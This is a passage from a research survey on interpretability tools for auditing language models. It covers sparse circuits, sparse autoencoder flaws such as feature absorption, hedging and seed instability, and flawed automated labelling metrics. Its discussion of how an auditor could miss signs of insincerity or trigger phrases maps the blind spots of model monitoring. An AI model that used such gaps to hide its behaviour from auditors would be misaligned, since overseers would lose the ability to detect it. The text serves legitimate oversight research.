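The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 that the circuit uses. Gao and colleagues therefore think that someone could have found the circuit without knowing the task in advance, as an auditor looking for unsuspected behaviour would need to. They are less hopeful about a circuit that distinguishes flat lists from nested ones, whose six channels have 283 connections.

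The list circuit provides good evidence that reading a circuit can explain behaviour. It estimates how deeply brackets are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.1 among 20 tokens but only 0.025 among 80, which is less than the 0.05 that one bracket gives among 20. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and the full model did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Unmatched brackets in a comment also caused errors in the sparse model, as expected from the circuit.

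The researchers chose three circuits because these looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Circuits for harder tasks still contained units with several roles.

### Whether the circuits are the model's own

A small circuit that does a task might not be the one the model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But pruning also found a circuit for the nonsense task of predicting "when" after a sentence about a woman and "is" after one about a man. About 30 units were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing between "she" and "he".

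Drori also pruned a model on sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by using the gender of the first name or by reversing the gender of the second. When both names had the same gender, the full model still gave the right answer an average probability of 0.81, so it was not just reversing the second. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that almost always failed on same-gender sentences, so an auditor who relied on one of these circuits would predict the wrong behaviour there.

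Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. These circuits came from setting deleted units to zero. That gave smaller circuits than setting them to their average values, as Gao and colleagues did, but it may have made the circuits less faithful. With averages, even the pronoun task needed about 100 units.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) studies single weights without choosing a task. The researchers set one weight to zero, found where the model's predictions changed, and asked a language model for a short rule describing those places. A good rule had to account for at least 75% of the weight's effect on the loss while applying to no more than half of the text. They tested each rule on ten new samples of text.

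| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M, dense | 0.4% |

Drori's two models have the same architecture, so sparse training probably accounts for most of the difference between them. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights had a reliable rule, but most of the surviving weights had no short explanation that passed the test.

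### The price, and a bridge to ordinary models

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Much of this inefficiency arises because AI chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up those blocks. The researchers expect some improvement but do not think sparse models will ever be as efficient as dense ones.

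Sparser weights also make a model less capable if its total size stays the same. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved both capability and readability, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes readability at that scale as a challenge. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses larger models of about 416 million weights, trained on steps in formal proofs. The sparsest keeps a tenth of its weights, or roughly 42 million.

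Developers are unlikely to deploy a model that costs 100 times as much to run, so an auditor would usually have a sparse stand-in for the deployed model. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two with bridges, small networks that translate between the activations of a dense model and those of a sparse one. They trained the sparse model and the bridges together, so that a mixture of layers from both models would predict the same text as the dense model.

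In one test, researchers took a string that opened with a double quotation mark and changed the sparse model's "quote type" value from double to single. After a bridge translated this change to the dense model, that model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A second test, on the punctuation at the end of a line of code, showed a weaker effect.

Gao and colleagues note that each bridge amounts to an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations. An auditor who uses one therefore has to trust a learned translation, which sparse training was meant to avoid. They suggest saving computation by training bridged models only on narrow but important kinds of text, such as text involving deception. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Gao's forum post about the work (2025), asked how the method would scale, since circuits for a model's high-level goals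 would presumably be far larger than the one for quotation marks.

### Sparse circuits in ordinary models

An auditor may not need a specially trained model if ordinary ones already have sparse circuits among their neurons. Arora and colleagues found a small circuit of neurons for matching verbs to subjects. They also studied how a chat-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They estimated each neuron's contribution to the answer and found 257 important neurons for this question. They then picked 23 with meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

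Changing the neurons' values supported most of these interpretations. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state, and five of the six groups could change its top answer. On most of the 50 questions, changing just one "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. The neurons' labels were less tidy than the group names. For example, one neuron in the "say Austin" group had a label about words ending in "un".

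This method works on the deployed model, needs no extra training and has no reconstruction error. But a circuit with few neurons can still have many connections. In the verb task, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reproduce just over 80% of the model's preference for the right verb form. The quotation-mark circuit has only nine, though the tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison. With so many connections, a computation may be hard to follow even if it uses few neurons.

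A reader of Drori's post suspected that neuron circuits might be misleading in the same way as pruned ones, but had not checked. The risk is probably smaller for neuron circuits, because Arora and colleagues rank neurons by their estimated effect rather than searching for the set with the best score. They concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and call for better ways to group and label the neurons automatically.

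## What does a sparse code distort or leave out?

Korznikov and colleagues could tell that an SAE only partly recovered the neurons of a small sparse model because they knew the right answer. Nobody knows the right answer for an ordinary language model, so evidence about what SAEs get wrong comes from mathematics, artificial data and properties that anyone can check, such as the first letter of a word. Most of the errors arise because SAEs are trained to find a dictionary that rebuilds activations with few latents, and those latents may not match the model's features.

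### When sparsity fixes the directions

A dictionary is identifiable if no other dictionary fits the data equally well, apart from one that lists the same latents in a different order. The dictionary learned by a plain VAE with a linear decoder isn't identifiable. Suppose it has two latents, z₁ and z₂, which are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. We can replace them with (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2, and replace their directions with the sum and difference of the old directions, also divided by √2. The new latents are again independent draws from the same bell curve, and they produce the same data. We therefore can't tell which pair is right, even with more data, so any proof that a method recovers the right latents needs a further assumption.

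Sparsity can provide a reason to prefer the original code to one that mixes its latents. If one latent stands for French and another for dogs, few texts will turn on both when the two topics rarely occur together. For most tokens that involve either topic, the original code then needs one latent and the mixed code needs two. Sparse connections, as in the oi-VAE, can also favor the original code, because mixing a latent for the leg with one for the head would connect both latents to both parts of the body. But sparsity helps only if the features often occur apart. If French and dogs always appeared together, a single latent for the pair would be sparser than the correct two.

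*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) cites several theorems that give such conditions. One, by Donoho and Elad, gives a condition under which an activation has only one sparsest code, assuming the dictionary is known. If a code has fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) non-zero latents, where μ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions in the dictionary, then every other code for that activation has more. If μ is 0.1, the guarantee covers codes with up to five latents. A dictionary of 16,384 directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small must contain a pair with an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.035, so the guarantee can't cover more than 14 latents. SAEs of that size often use 32 or 64 latents per activation. Their codes may still be unique in most cases, but this theorem doesn't establish it.

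Learning the dictionary along with the codes is harder. Another theorem on the list allows the number of active latents to grow with 1/μ² instead of 1/μ, but it guarantees only that the true dictionary is better than those very close to it. Even with the right dictionary, the encoder may choose the wrong latents. An SAE's encoder computes each code in one pass, and Lamsiyah and colleagues cite work showing that this can be less accurate than a separate search for each input.

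### One feature, several latents

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, tested dictionaries on a simple property, the first letter of a token. They prompted Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of words, trained a linear probe for each letter on the model's activations, and looked for the latent that best matched each probe. In one dictionary with 16,384 latents, two matched the letter L, one activating on words that start with a lowercase l and the other on words that start with a capital L.

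Splitting occurs when several latents in a wide dictionary divide up a feature that one latent might cover in a narrower dictionary. For example, latents for algebra and geometry might replace a single latent for mathematics. To detect splitting, Chanin and colleagues built classifiers from the most useful latent, then the best two, and so on. They counted a split when adding one more latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. F1 combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases the classifier finds). They found more splits in sparser dictionaries.

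Splitting does little harm if an auditor finds all the parts, but an auditor who finds only the lowercase latent will miss "London". Splitting also makes it unclear when a latent is specific enough. In a study that Chanin and colleagues cite, researchers trained a second SAE on the directions of the first. The second SAE broke a latent for Einstein into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

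### Why the "starts with S" latent stays off on "short"

Absorption is a more serious form of splitting, because the general latent still appears to cover the whole feature. Suppose that "starts with S" and "is the word short" have perpendicular directions of length one, and that the activation for "short" contains both at strength 1. Two dictionaries can rebuild it perfectly:

| Dictionary | "Starts with S" latent | "Short" latent | L0 | Sum of values | Reconstruction error |
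|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| "Short" direction includes "starts with S" | 0 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

An L1 penalty favours the second dictionary because its activations sum to 1.41 instead of 2. A TopK rule favours it because it leaves one of the K active slots free for another latent. The "starts with S" latent still activates for "snake" and "sand", but its encoder has learned to switch it off for "short".

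Chanin and colleagues prove that the loss falls steadily as the specific latent takes over more of the general direction, so training does not have to pass through a higher loss first. If "short" makes up a share p of the tokens, moving a fraction δ of the "starts with S" direction into the "short" latent lowers the average L1 penalty in proportion to δp and adds no reconstruction error. In the proof, the "short" direction can grow longer. If its length stays at one, as in the table, the reduction is smaller but still increases with δ.

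In an experiment with four artificial features and four latents, the SAE recovered every feature when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the SAE learned the absorbing solution instead.

The "short" example comes from a real dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. Its latent 6510 identifies words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81, but it stays off for "short", a word the model can spell. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", comes on instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it comes on about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much of the S direction.

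Setting latent 1085 to zero harmed the model's choice of first letter far more than zeroing any other latent. When Chanin and colleagues removed the S component from the latent's direction and repeated the test, the effect almost disappeared. The code therefore still contained the information that "short" starts with S, and this information still affected the answer, but a person reading the labels would see only a latent for the word "short".

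They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general latent is completely off and one other latent has by far the largest effect. It misses partial absorption, which appeared in artificial data when the strength of the general feature varied. With both features at strength 1, the general latent's value was only 0.22, and when the general feature weakened to 0.75, its latent switched off.

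First letters are an extreme case, since the word "short" always starts with S. The proof also requires that the specific feature never occur without the general one, although partial absorption appeared in artificial data even when the specific feature occurred alone in 5% of its appearances. The features that interest auditors may well have the same structure. For example, if flattery has its own latent, a latent for "insincere answer" might activate on most insincere answers but not on flattering ones.

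### Narrow dictionaries mix features

Absorption can occur only if the dictionary has a latent for each feature. When an SAE has fewer latents than features, it can instead mix correlated features into one latent. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this hedging.

One of their calculations shows why. Suppose an SAE has only one latent, 30% of tokens concern dogs in general, and another 10% concern poodles. The poodle tokens contain both a "dog" and a "poodle" feature. If the latent points exactly along the "dog" direction, each poodle token has a squared error of 1, so the average over all tokens is 0.1. Tilting the latent about 17 degrees towards "poodle" adds a small error on the other dog tokens but lowers the average to 0.07. The best single latent is therefore a mixture, and adding a sparsity penalty did not change this.

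If two features rarely occur together, the latent for one includes a negative component of the other. A sparsity penalty can't prevent this, because the negative component doesn't make the latent activate more often.

To measure hedging in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to each trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent had absorbed part of a feature because the SAE had too few latents, its direction should lose that part once the feature has its own latent. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement expected along random directions. Across widths from 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was worst in SAEs with 4,096 or fewer, but every SAE showed some.

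In one case, a single added latent came to track style sheets in web page code. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction tracked "rel", an attribute often used to link a page to its style sheet. Hedging would be expected to mix a related pair like this.

Widening a dictionary reduces hedging but tends to increase absorption. An auditor therefore can't avoid both by choosing the right width.

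### Too small an L0 has a similar effect

When too few latents can be on at once, an SAE can also lower its error by mixing features, even if it has a latent for every feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated data from 50 perpendicular features, with 11 present on average. An SAE trained with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features, but the mean squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of the correct dictionary at the same L0.

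An incorrect dictionary can therefore give better reconstruction than the correct one. This weakens comparisons that rank SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, including many in the earlier sections. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, small changes to the correct dictionary can reduce the error, so training moves away from the correct dictionary. In a smaller example with a true L0 of 2, they started an SAE at the correct solution and set L0 to 1.8, and its latents still became mixed.

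An L0 of 18 also produced mixtures, but many latents remained correct. The starting L0 affected the result too. An SAE that started with an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 recovered the features, while one that started at 2 and went up to 11 kept many wrong latents.

Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring the average cosine similarity between latents' directions, ignoring sign, because latents that mix the same features overlap more. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. In dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers built from a few latents also did best at an L0 near 200 on a benchmark of more than 100 tasks. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100.

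There is good evidence that these SAEs are too sparse, but the figure of 200 is uncertain. In one Gemma layer, the similarity was almost flat over a wide range. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to become purer while others became more mixed, which suggests that no single L0 suits every latent. The first-letter experiments also suggest values below 200, because the cleanest letter latents in Gemma came from dictionaries with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones.

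### Repairs that trade one error for another

The Matryoshka SAE is the main proposed repair for absorption. Its latents have a fixed order, and its loss adds up the errors of several nested dictionaries. In one version that Chanin and colleagues trained, the first 128 latents had to rebuild each activation on their own, as did the first 512, the first 2,048, the first 8,192 and all 32,768. Suppose the "starts with S" latent is among the first 128 and the "short" latent comes much later. If the "starts with S" latent stays off for "short", the smallest dictionary has no latent to replace it, so that dictionary's error rises.

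The smallest dictionary has only 128 latents, which causes hedging. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it, so the two errors can partly cancel. Chanin and colleagues therefore gave the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss. In an artificial example with one general and three specific features, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary gave an almost perfect result.

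On Gemma 2 2B, the researchers gave each dictionary 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This did better than both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on three benchmarks and kept absorption low. But results on a fourth benchmark, which should measure much the same thing as one of the three, were better with larger weights on the small dictionaries, and the researchers couldn't explain the disagreement. They also show that one weight can't always balance the errors for every feature.

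Masked regularisation changes the training text instead. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) replaced 30% of the tokens with "..." before passing the text to the language model, then trained the SAE on the resulting activations. They hoped this would break up the co-occurrence patterns that encourage absorption. The table shows their results for Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 latents, where a higher score means less absorption.

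| Language model | Masking | L0 = 20 | L0 = 40 | L0 = 80 | L0 = 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | No | 86.1 | 91.6 | 94.7 | 97.4 |
| Pythia 160M | Yes | 88.5 | 93.5 | 96.4 | 98.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | No | 90.8 | 97.4 | 99.0 | 99.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Yes | 94.6 | 98.8 | 97.3 | 99.0 |

Masking helped most in the sparsest dictionaries and made absorption slightly worse in the two densest Gemma dictionaries. Masking half the tokens instead of 30% raised the Pythia score at an L0 of 20 to 89.6 but lowered the variance explained from 71.3% to 69.5%. It is also unclear why masking should help with first letters, since replacing "short" with "..." removes the word and its initial S together, and the word still never appears without the S. The changed context might help in some other way, but the experiments don't show how.

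### Different random seeds give different latents

An SAE starts training from random weights set by a number called the seed. If activations determined a single best dictionary and training reliably found it, the seed wouldn't matter. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this by training two SAEs from different seeds, each with 32,768 latents, on the same activations from Pythia 160M in the same order. They matched each latent in one dictionary with a partner in the other, once by encoder weights and once by direction. They called a latent shared if both methods gave the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

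Only 42% of the latents were shared between SAEs. For SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the latents that appeared in only one dictionary were readable. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it activated. Its closest match in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. An auditor with a single dictionary would therefore miss readable latents that another training run would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of the model's features.

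Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2. On average, a latent from one SAE reappeared in about 75% of the others. This is much higher than 42%, but their test was easier because it compared only the latents' directions and let several latents match the same partner. Their SAEs were also narrower, and Paulo and Belrose had found more overlap between narrower SAEs.

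Gerasimov and colleagues called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The shares depended on how the SAE enforced sparsity:

| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
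| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The L1 penalty gave the most reproducible latents but the worst reconstruction. With more training, TopK became more reproducible until the share of unstable latents levelled off near 8% after 10 billion tokens. Raising L0 made TopK less reproducible, which is a possible problem for the advice to raise L0 towards 200. However, these experiments stopped at an L0 of 80, so they don't show whether reproducibility would improve nearer the correct value.

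A stable latent can also be wrong. Training favors absorbing "short" regardless of the seed, so every run may learn the same faulty "starts with S" latent.

Unstable latents had less effect than stable ones. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable latents, and their labels were more likely to describe fragments of spelling. To compensate for the difference in frequency, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. This result is an average, however, and an auditor might care about a latent that rarely affects prediction.

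However, the unstable latents were reproducible as a group, because their directions spanned roughly the same space in different SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each run finds the same space but divides it differently. They tested this on artificial 32-dimensional data in which 80 features had their own directions and another 20 lay in a shared plane. The 80 reappeared almost every time, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the explanation can work, but not that it accounts for every unstable latent in GPT-2.

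Combining several training runs can produce a more reproducible dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents, removed near-duplicates, kept those that reappeared most often and trained the result briefly. The resulting dictionary explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE. However, the method requires several training runs and discards the unusual latents, some of which may be readable.

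Group bias adaptation aims to recover features both consistently and correctly. It assigns latents to groups, gives each group a target for how often its latents should activate, and adjusts the encoder's offsets to meet that target. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that, in a test with 128 known features, the method recovered all of the features when the groups covered their true frequencies, but only 3.9% when the frequencies were wrong. TopK recovered 98.4% with k = 20 and 23.4% with k = 50. The best result therefore depended on knowing the features' true frequencies, which nobody knows for a language model.

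### Features that are curves or planes

An SAE gives each latent one direction, but a feature may need more than one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite work by Engels and colleagues showing that language models represent some concepts as circles. Suppose a model spaces the seven days of the week evenly around a circle. At least two different dictionaries can reconstruct every day perfectly. One has seven directions and represents each day with a single latent. Another has four directions, pointing up, down, left and right, and represents each day with one or two latents.

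Neither set of latents shows the circle. With seven separate latents, nothing in the code for Monday indicates that it is next to Sunday, and with four, no latent stands for a day. An auditor can recover the shape only by examining several latents together. Different runs can also divide the same plane or circle differently, which may explain part of the seed problem.

Some newer methods learn planes, larger subspaces or curved surfaces instead of single directions. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the value of these methods depends on whether the groups they find capture the distinction a researcher wants to study.

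### What remains in the reconstruction error

Information can also be missing from the latents. Gao and colleagues found with GPT-4 that even very wide dictionaries leave part of each activation unexplained. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, whose work Chanin and colleagues cite, found that some of this error cannot be broken down into linear directions, so adding more latents of the same kind may not be enough to capture it.

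Researchers can prevent the reconstruction error from disturbing a language model by adding it back to the reconstruction, as Chanin and colleagues did in the first-letter tests. This restores the original activation, so the model behaves normally until somebody changes a latent. Experiments on individual latents become cleaner, but whatever the model does with the error remains unlabelled. An auditor could account for every active latent and still miss the part of the activation that produced the behaviour.

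### Rare concepts and unfamiliar text

A dictionary has a limited number of latents, and training uses them where they reduce the average error most. A feature with strength 1 on one token in a thousand adds 0.001 to the average squared error if the SAE ignores it. A feature with strength 4 on one token in a million adds only 0.000016, so representing the first feature reduces the error about 60 times as much. But the second might be what an auditor is looking for, such as a model's reaction to a particular trigger phrase. If the training text never contains the phrase, learning a latent for it would not reduce the training error at all.

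Lamsiyah and colleagues describe two ways to improve coverage of rare concepts. One is to include more specialised text in the training data. The other, tilted risk, changes the loss to give examples with large errors more weight than an average would. The first can help with subjects somebody has thought of, and the second with examples that already produce large errors, but neither can supply a concept that is absent from the data.

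A related problem arises when an auditor applies a dictionary to text unlike its training data, because the encoder's rules for switching latents on depend on which features occurred together during training, and those patterns may no longer hold. Narayanaswamy and colleagues trained classifiers on SAE latents and tested them on eight datasets that differed from the classifiers' training data. Masking improved the average score by 1.48 percentage points for Pythia and 2.4 for Gemma. Classifiers trained on the raw activations still did better, so those activations must have held useful information that the latents had lost or made harder to use.

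The text used to train the SAE can also be unfamiliar to the language model. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a study that trained SAEs on text written by the language model itself and found that the latents were more consistent across seeds. But ordinary samples from a model may not include the rare behaviour an auditor is looking for.

### What an inactive latent means for an auditor

Suppose an auditor reads a transcript and the latent labelled "insincere answer" stays off. The model may not have represented insincerity. But a more specific latent may have absorbed the feature, the feature may have split across several latents and a different one activated, or the labelled latent's activation may have fallen just below the threshold. The information may also be in the reconstruction error, or the labelled latent may be dead.

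The lower a latent's recall, the less its inactivity shows that the feature is absent. If a feature is present on 10% of tokens and its latent detects 90% of these with no false alarms, the chance that the feature is present when the latent is off is about 1%. If recall is 50%, the chance is about 5%. In the first-letter tests, latents in very sparse dictionaries tended to have high precision but low recall, so an active latent was safer to rely on than an inactive one.

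Reading more text doesn't always help, because a latent's misses aren't random. If its misses were independent, a latent with 50% recall would miss ten cases in a row about one time in a thousand, but it can miss all ten if they involve the same absorbed word.

When an auditor has labelled examples, a linear probe trained on the raw activations can show which cases the latent misses. The auditor can then search for other latents whose directions overlap with the probe's, as latent 1085's did. The auditor has no labelled examples of a property nobody has thought of, and so can't estimate recall or run this check.

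## How can one test whether a surviving latent is readable?

An auditor without labelled examples has to find latents by reading their labels. Testing a label requires one party to write it and another to use it to make predictions about unseen text. Because there can be thousands or millions of latents, researchers usually use language models for both tasks.

### From top examples to a score

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, followed a typical procedure for each latent:

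1. They collected up to 15 passages that activated the latent most strongly.
2. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, for a short description of what activated it.
3. They put together 100 test passages, 50 that activated the latent at various strengths and 50 random ones that did not.
4. They gave the description to a second copy of GPT-4o-mini, which predicted whether each passage activated the latent.

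The score is the share of correct predictions, and guessing would give 0.5. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) describe two variants in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In fuzzing, the judge sees passages with certain words marked and decides whether those words activate the latent. In simulation, the judge predicts the latent's values, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual values. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so most researchers use the tests that need less.

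The choice of test passages can decide the result. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a latent that activates on mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A test on 100 random tokens would contain no activating token 99% of the time. Any label that predicts "off" for all 100 tokens would then score 100%, even if it is wrong about what activates the latent.

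Suppose 80% of the passages that activate this latent are about Socrates, including all the strongest ones. The next table shows how three labels would score with a judge who makes no mistakes. Each test has 50 activating and 50 non-activating passages. The hard negatives, which resemble the activating passages but don't activate the latent, consist of 25 passages about Plato and Aristotle and 25 about San Francisco.

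| Label | Strongest passages, random negatives | Passages of all strengths, random negatives | Passages of all strengths, hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Socrates" | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| "Greek philosophers" | 100% | 90% | 65% |
| "Socrates or Los Angeles" | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the labeller and the judge see only the strongest passages, they miss the latent's weaker activations on Los Angeles, and all three labels look perfect. Hard negatives show that "Greek philosophers" is too broad, because that label wrongly predicts that the latent activates on Plato. They can't show that "Socrates" is incomplete, because that label is wrong only on passages that do activate the latent. A good test therefore needs both weakly activating passages and hard negatives. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly count a label as weakly supported if it is based only on selected activating examples, moderately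 supported if it predicts unseen examples, and more strongly supported if it survives hard negatives and counterexamples.

Heap and colleagues published an example from Pythia 6.9B resembling the Socrates latent. The three passages that activate this latent most strongly all do so on the word "security", but its machine-written label also mentions "oz", which appeared less often. Anyone who read only those three passages would have labelled it "security".

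A latent can also score low because the language model labelled it badly. Another of their latents activates on the letters "lat" in words such as "latimes" and "Dovlatov". The model described it as "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts", which is useless for predicting where the latent activates, although a person can see the pattern in seconds.

Yes-or-no predictions ignore how strongly a latent activates. Zhang and Wang give the judge three passages with low, medium and high activation, and count an answer as correct only if it ranks all three in the right order. Guessing succeeds one time in six. To check the method, they made 80 artificial latents and gave each a correct label and a wrong one that swapped what activates it strongly with what activates it moderately. The correct label scored higher on the ranking test for all 80 latents, but on yes-or-no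 tests for at most 22.

### One label for a hundred latents

A label can predict a latent's activations well and still fail to distinguish it from other latents. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that researchers had labelled by hand for an earlier project. The researchers had used only 235 different labels. About 82% of the latents shared a label with at least one other, and 101 had the label "plural nouns".

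Picking one latent out of 722 takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits. On average, a label supplied 6.65 bits and left 2.85, equivalent to choosing among about seven latents. The researchers knew their labels were incomplete. They had written notes on 70 latents, and 39 of these notes contained qualifications such as "mostly" or "except". Notes on the "plural nouns" latents mention algebra, scientific text and several languages.

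These figures probably overstate the problem for a single dictionary, because McCann pooled two models and many layers. A model may well represent plural nouns at several layers, and more than half of the reused labels appeared in at least two of them. Many of the labels also concern a narrow area of grammar, where similar latents are likely. Still, an auditor who searches for a label across a whole model would get a similar pooled list.

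McCann proposes, but did not run, a test called discrimination scoring. Suppose two latents have the label "plural nouns", but one activates in algebra and the other in news reports. The judge sees the label with two passages, one that activates only the first latent and one that activates only the second, and must pick the one that activates the first. The label fits both passages, so the judge is right about half the time. With the label "plural nouns in algebra", the judge would do much better. With eight similar latents and four pairs of passages for each, the test takes roughly 32 times as much work as ordinary scoring.

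Better labelling might remove some collisions. *SAEExplainer* (2026) compares the labels published on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, with labels from a language model that the researchers trained to write them. For 2,000 latents of Llama 3.1 8B, the trained model's labels tended to be narrower, and they distinguished unrelated latents more clearly.

### Readable latents in a network that has learned nothing

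Heap and colleagues tested whether good scores show that an SAE has found something the language model learned. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, trained TopK SAEs on the resulting activations, and scored 100 latents from each SAE by fuzzing. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so the model's input carried no consistent information about the text.

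In the control, scores were close to chance. In Pythia 6.9B, the curves for the random models overlapped with those for the trained one. The gap between random and trained was wider in the smallest models. This agrees with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

A random network can produce readable latents because it preserves structure already in its input. Suppose the input x is a sparse combination of directions, x = Dz, where few entries of z are non-zero. Multiplying x by a random matrix W gives (WD)z. The directions have changed, but the same few entries of z describe the result, so an SAE could still recover them. If each entry stands for a word, the SAE finds latents for words. For example, one latent in an untrained Pythia 6.9B activated on the word "papers", which makes it easy to label.

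To tell single-word latents from more abstract ones, Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation spread over different tokens. Entropy is 0 bits for a latent that activates on a single token and 3 bits for one that divides its activation equally among eight. It increased in later layers of the trained models, but in the random models it was generally lower and did not increase with depth. Only the trained models had latents with both high entropy and high scores, meaning that they responded to many different words and still had an accurate label. So trained models do contain latents that are more abstract, but an average score doesn't reveal them because it also includes the single-word latents.

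### Dictionaries that are partly random

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and trained three kinds of partly random SAE on Gemma 2 2B. In the first, the dictionary was a fixed set of random directions. In the second, each direction could turn by at most 37 degrees from a random start, which keeps its cosine similarity with that start at 0.8 or higher. In the third, the encoder's weights stayed random and training adjusted only the thresholds and the dictionary. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160. Classification accuracy is for a classifier that uses only the best latent for a concept. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language its people speak.

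| SAE | Variance explained | Classification accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions close to random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The average label score was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.87 or 0.88 (the paper gives both figures) for the one whose directions stayed close to their random start. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that any given feature has less than a one in 10³¹⁵ chance of lying within 37 degrees of one of the random starting directions. They conclude that the standard scores are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

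The calculation is correct for an exact match, but training can teach a latent a lot by rotating its direction only 37 degrees. After that rotation, the direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction, and it can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to the start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, almost every feature is nearly perpendicular to a random start. The "starts with S" latent in the previous section had a similarity of about 0.6 to the probe for S and was readable despite its gaps, so this SAE is far from random.

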